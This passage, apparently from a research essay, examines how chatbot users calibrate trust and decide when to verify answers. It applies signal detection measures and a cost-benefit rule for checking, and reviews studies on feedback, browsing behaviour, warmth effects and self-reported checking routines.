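*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes the same problem in terms of signal detection. This method separates how well people tell wrong answers from right ones (their sensitivity) from how readily they reject answers in general (their criterion). If H is the share of wrong answers a person rejects and F is the share of right answers they reject,

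sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty display rejected 48% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.9. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, whether they reject 5% of them or 95%.

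Overreliance in this sense means using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and blanket suspicion means using one too strict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction and measures how much a person loses from each problem, compared with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI may only make their criterion stricter, in which case they will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

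### When a check is worth its cost

Even a tenant with perfectly calibrated trust shouldn't check every doubtful answer, because checking takes time. A simple rule is to verify an answer when

p × d × L > c.

Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check would catch the error, L the loss from acting on the error and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the tenant bears the cost c plus an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L from errors the check misses. The check is worth making if the reduction in expected loss, p × d × L, is more than c.

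The next table applies the rule to two answers, using made-up numbers. In the first case, the tenant wants a song's name to mention to a friend. In the second, the tenant plans to file a legal claim on day 31 and would lose a $100 fee if the landlord still had time to pay.

| | Song title | Deposit deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error (p) | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the check catches it (d) | 90% | 98% |
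| Loss from the error (L) | $1 | $100 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $1 | $5 |
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | $0.045 | $19.60 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A stricter check is justified if the resources it uses are worth no more than the expected loss from the extra errors it would catch. The check uses the same resources whether or not there is an error to find.

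*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models a worker who can hand a task to AI. In the model, a worker who catches an error still has to redo the task, so L should include only the part of the loss that catching the error would avoid. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly switch the best choice from delegating with checks to delegating without checks.

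The simple rule leaves out false alarms. If a check makes the tenant reject a fraction f of right answers, and each such rejection costs R, the expected saving falls by (1 − p) × f × R. This matters most for self-checks, which can flag many right answers.

The rule can also mislead the tenant if they apply it to one check at a time. Suppose that asking "Are you sure?" takes five cents' worth of time and exposes 10% of errors. The expected saving on the deposit question is 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 = $2, so the rule favors asking. Asking is worth $1.95 after subtracting the time it takes, while looking up the housing code is worth $14.60. If the reply reassures the tenant enough to skip the code, the tenant would be better off not asking.

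Trust affects the rule only through p, the tenant's estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. The other three quantities depend on the check and the situation, so two tenants with the same trust can have good reasons to check different answers. Lee and See similarly write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Less checking isn't always a sign of complacency. If a better model cut the chance of a wrong deadline from 20% to 2%, the expected saving would fall to $1.96, and the $5 lookup would no longer be worth it.

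Some users already reason partly like this. The participant in the German survey took account of L by checking more when a mistake would matter more, and of p by checking more when they knew less about the subject or an answer seemed illogical. The participant didn't mention the time or effort a check takes, or its chance of catching a mistake, which varies a great deal between asking the model "Are you sure?" and consulting the housing code.

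### From noticing an error to better trust

The case that checking habits show calibrated trust rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user noticed that a model had made an error.
2. The user changed how they deal with answers because of it.
3. The new behaviour separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Therefore, the user's trust is better calibrated than before.

The first premise holds for many people, since most users in the German survey remembered a hallucination. There is less evidence for the second, and it comes mostly from people's memories of how they changed. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found in a survey that people considered verification important but did not do it consistently or systematically.

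Experiments show that people can learn when to trust an AI if they find out each time whether it was right. In an online experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

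Over 50 rounds, participants who saw reasonable confidence levels went from accepting 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones to accepting 90% and 18%. By the formula above, their sensitivity rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. A second group, whose AI was overconfident, learned to discount its confidence and finished with similar results. A third group had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low, and 44% of them failed to learn this.

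Participants worked under very favourable conditions. Someone who made perfect use of the AI's confidence scores could have judged 97% of its answers correctly, and participants got feedback every time. Chatbot users usually see no confidence score and often never learn whether an answer was right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without feedback. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and in the first four conversations this was the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment left out this feedback, and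 a third compared the two versions directly.

| | Persuaded by a helpful model | Persuaded by an unhelpful model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. Participants generally relied on the model from the start and became warier only when they had evidence that it was wrong. Five conversations give people little time to learn, but the misleading model was wrong in all of the first four, so it should have been fairly easy to recognise.

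*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites an earlier study by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback on an AI's performance fell back on rules of thumb that led to both overreliance and underreliance.

Outside the laboratory, users have to get most of this feedback themselves. A tenant who checks a deadline in the housing code learns whether the chatbot was right, and perhaps something about how reliable it is on local rules, but may learn neither by only asking it "Are you sure?" The second premise therefore depends partly on how people check.

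### Do people check the answers that are wrong?

The third premise is that users pick out the doubtful answers to check and that they end up accepting more right answers than wrong ones. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people with no uncertainty display did not search significantly more often for wrong answers than for right ones, yet they accepted about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. They also gave the right answers an average confidence rating of 4.20 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for the wrong ones. Participants gave their final answers and these ratings after they'd had the chance to check. So they told right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but apparently not by choosing the wrong ones to look up. (The questions were yes-or-no, so accepting 52% of the wrong answers is no better than tossing a coin.)

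Yazan and colleagues found the same pattern when they recorded the browsing of 199 people with an average age of 46. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

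The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants visited an ordinary website, consulted another AI source or sent the chatbot a message. These estimates are imprecise, and the odds of visiting a website could have been anywhere from about 40% lower to 70% higher when the answer was right. But after adjusting for participants' trust and other factors, the odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right.

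Most participants looked up either all six questions on ordinary websites or none, which doesn't match their own accounts very well. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, but only 54 visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others. Some of the rest may have varied how often they used AI sources.

The all-or-nothing pattern isn't necessarily irrational. A correct answer earned the same 10 pence bonus on every question, and all six questions were obscure, so p, d, L and c may have seemed much the same each time. If so, the same choice would be best for all six under the rule. Half of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect check was worth only 5 pence on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate. The 82 people who looked up every question presumably wanted to be right for other reasons.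 Even if they had got everything right, their accuracy would have come from checking rather than from calibrated trust, since they showed the same doubt about every answer.

### Trust, difficulty and warmth

Trust was the clearest predictor of who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit ordinary websites or other AI sources, and more likely to send messages to the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing trust largely determines whether they check. However, they measured trust after the six questions, so some people may have reported less trust because they had looked things up and found that the chatbot was often wrong.

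The next table shows how several characteristics and behaviours were related to whether participants' final answers were correct. A figure of 2 means the odds of a correct answer doubled with each one-standard-deviation increase, and a figure below 1 means the odds fell.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Judged difficulty of the question for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
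| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge of AI terms | 0.9 (could be chance) | 1.5 |
| Number of AI sources visited | 1.7 | 1.1 (could be chance) |
| Number of other websites visited | 0.9 (could be chance) | 1.1 (could be chance) |

People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Familiarity with the topic had the same effects, and judging the question to be difficult for the chatbot had the opposite effects. In signal detection terms, these three factors mainly shifted people's criterion, which is how readily they agreed with the chatbot. Trusting people agreed more often but were no better at telling when to agree. Participants judged difficulty only after answering, so some may have rated a question as hard because they had found the chatbot's answer to be wrong.

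Knowledge of AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", looks more like a sign of better judgment. People who knew more of these terms tended to answer more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, and were not detectably less accurate when it was right. This knowledge didn't predict who checked, so it may have helped people evaluate what they read.

Participants who consulted other AI sources did better when the chatbot was right but not detectably better when it was wrong. This could be because a second model often confirms right answers but makes some of the same mistakes as the first. However, the gap between 1.7 and 1.1 could also be due to chance.

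Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers with other AI tools, but a further analysis makes that advice less convincing. People who used other AI sources more than average were more accurate overall, though they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these sources more than they usually did. People who consult several AI tools may simply be more careful or more skilled in other ways.

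Visiting ordinary websites had no detectable benefit. This result probably doesn't apply to the tenant, because a city's own housing code is a much better check than the web searches in the study. For each question, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, which made a web search an unusually poor check.

About half of the participants had a "warm" chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!". Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked or on the accuracy of their final answers. It roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer, which Yazan and colleagues present as a hidden cause of overreliance. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make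 people agree more in general, which would again be a change of criterion.

The experiment is also a limited guide to everyday behaviour. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the browser extension, and those who remained may have been unusually patient or unconcerned about privacy. They faced a far higher error rate than they would when asking a current chatbot ordinary questions.

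### Trust and checking among frequent users

*Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae's July 2026 study of 153 chatbot users, found almost no correlation between how much people said they trusted a chatbot's answers and how much they said they checked them. Two thirds of the participants used a chatbot every day. Participants rated how far they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". 37% agreed with the first statement and 67% with the second, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). If people checked mainly because they distrusted a chatbot, those who trusted it most should check least, and the correlation would be negative.

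Pyae interprets verification as "routine epistemic governance", a regular practice, like proofreading, that people can follow even when they trust the source. Some of the written comments fit this interpretation well. One participant usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but added "i always check the response". Participants also had general rules about what to check, with 68% always verifying factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas.

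The statistical result is less firm than it appears. Five participants gave the same rating to all ten statements in the survey, which pushes correlations upward. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This could still be chance, but it is also consistent with trusting users checking somewhat less. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one statement each, and the noise in such short measures tends to make a real relationship look weaker.

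The sample was also narrow. Pyae recruited participants from online communities interested in technology. More than half were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and about three quarters were in computing or engineering. Checking may be routine in this group but much less common among older people or occasional users.

This may not conflict with Yazan and colleagues' result that trusting people visited fewer outside sources, because Pyae's statement doesn't specify how people double-check. In the browsing experiment, trusting people were less likely to leave the chatbot and more likely to ask it something else. If Pyae's participants counted both as double-checking, the two tendencies could have cancelled out. Differences in stakes may also have hidden a relationship between trust and checking, because Pyae asked about chatbot use in general. Someone who trusts a chatbot but uses it for coursework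 may have more reason to check than someone who distrusts it and only asks for recipes.

Pyae's account explains how trust and checking can go together, but a checking routine can be sensible or wasteful. Proofreading makes sense because errors are fairly common, easy to fix before printing and embarrassing afterwards. By the same reasoning, a student who always recalculates the numbers in a lab report probably has a better routine than one who responds to every doubtful number by asking the AI model "Are you sure?", which is a poor check. Both students could truthfully tell Pyae that they double-check, and the survey did not measure whether the answers were right or whether the checks found errors.

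A checking routine can also become outdated. A user who formed the habit when one answer in five was wrong may keep it when only one in fifty is. Someone who needed only light checks for easy questions may also check too little after starting to ask about local law.

### Four explanations for checking habits

One explanation is that users learn from experience which answers to doubt. Li and Steyvers' experiment is the best evidence that people can do this, and Jones and colleagues' participants did so when they had feedback. But Yazan and colleagues found no sign of it. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people were about as likely to visit ordinary websites for later questions as for earlier ones. Six questions may be too few to learn from, and the people who looked up every question from the start could not have checked more.

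Checking may also serve mainly to reassure people. Citations can raise trust even among readers who don't open them, and trusting users often put their follow-up questions to the same chatbot. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for judging AI answers about a document. People who got an explanation written by a language model trusted and accepted the answers more than people who had only the document, and so missed errors. People who got passages retrieved from the document accepted the answers less. Both aids saved time without making people less accurate overall, so some of the reassurance was justified. Reassurance is most likely to do harm when the text that provides it recommends an answer, as these explanations did.

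The main support for the view that checking is a routine comes from Pyae's survey and the German survey, in which 38% of participants said they always verified. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who say "always" often make exceptions. But the routine view explains why people would check answers they already trust, which the reassurance view doesn't.

Finally, some people may be more inclined to check than others. The browsing experiment supports this most directly, since checking varied enormously between people but hardly at all between questions. The clustering of scrutiny that Biswas and Lin found in chat logs is also consistent with this. The features they adjusted for, including the model and the topic and type of the opening request, explained only a small part of it, although harder tasks or worse answers could explain some of the rest. Lee and See also report that some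 people's trust in a machine changes a great deal with its performance, while other people's hardly changes.

People with a trusting disposition sometimes catch more errors than others do. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the rest detected 18.7%. In Yazan and colleagues' study, however, trusting people did worse than others when the chatbot was wrong. The link between general trust and catching errors evidently depends on the task.

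These explanations are hard to tell apart in a study that lasts an hour or less. Someone who checks the answers to all six questions may be naturally cautious, may be following a routine from work, or may have picked up the habit years ago after being given an invented reference. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several months while the chatbot's error rate rose for one kind of question, such as those about local rules. If users learn from experience, they should check those answers more often, but not the others. If they follow a routine or a personal tendency, their checking should hardly change. If they mainly want reassurance, they may keep asking for sources as often as before and accept more wrong answers.
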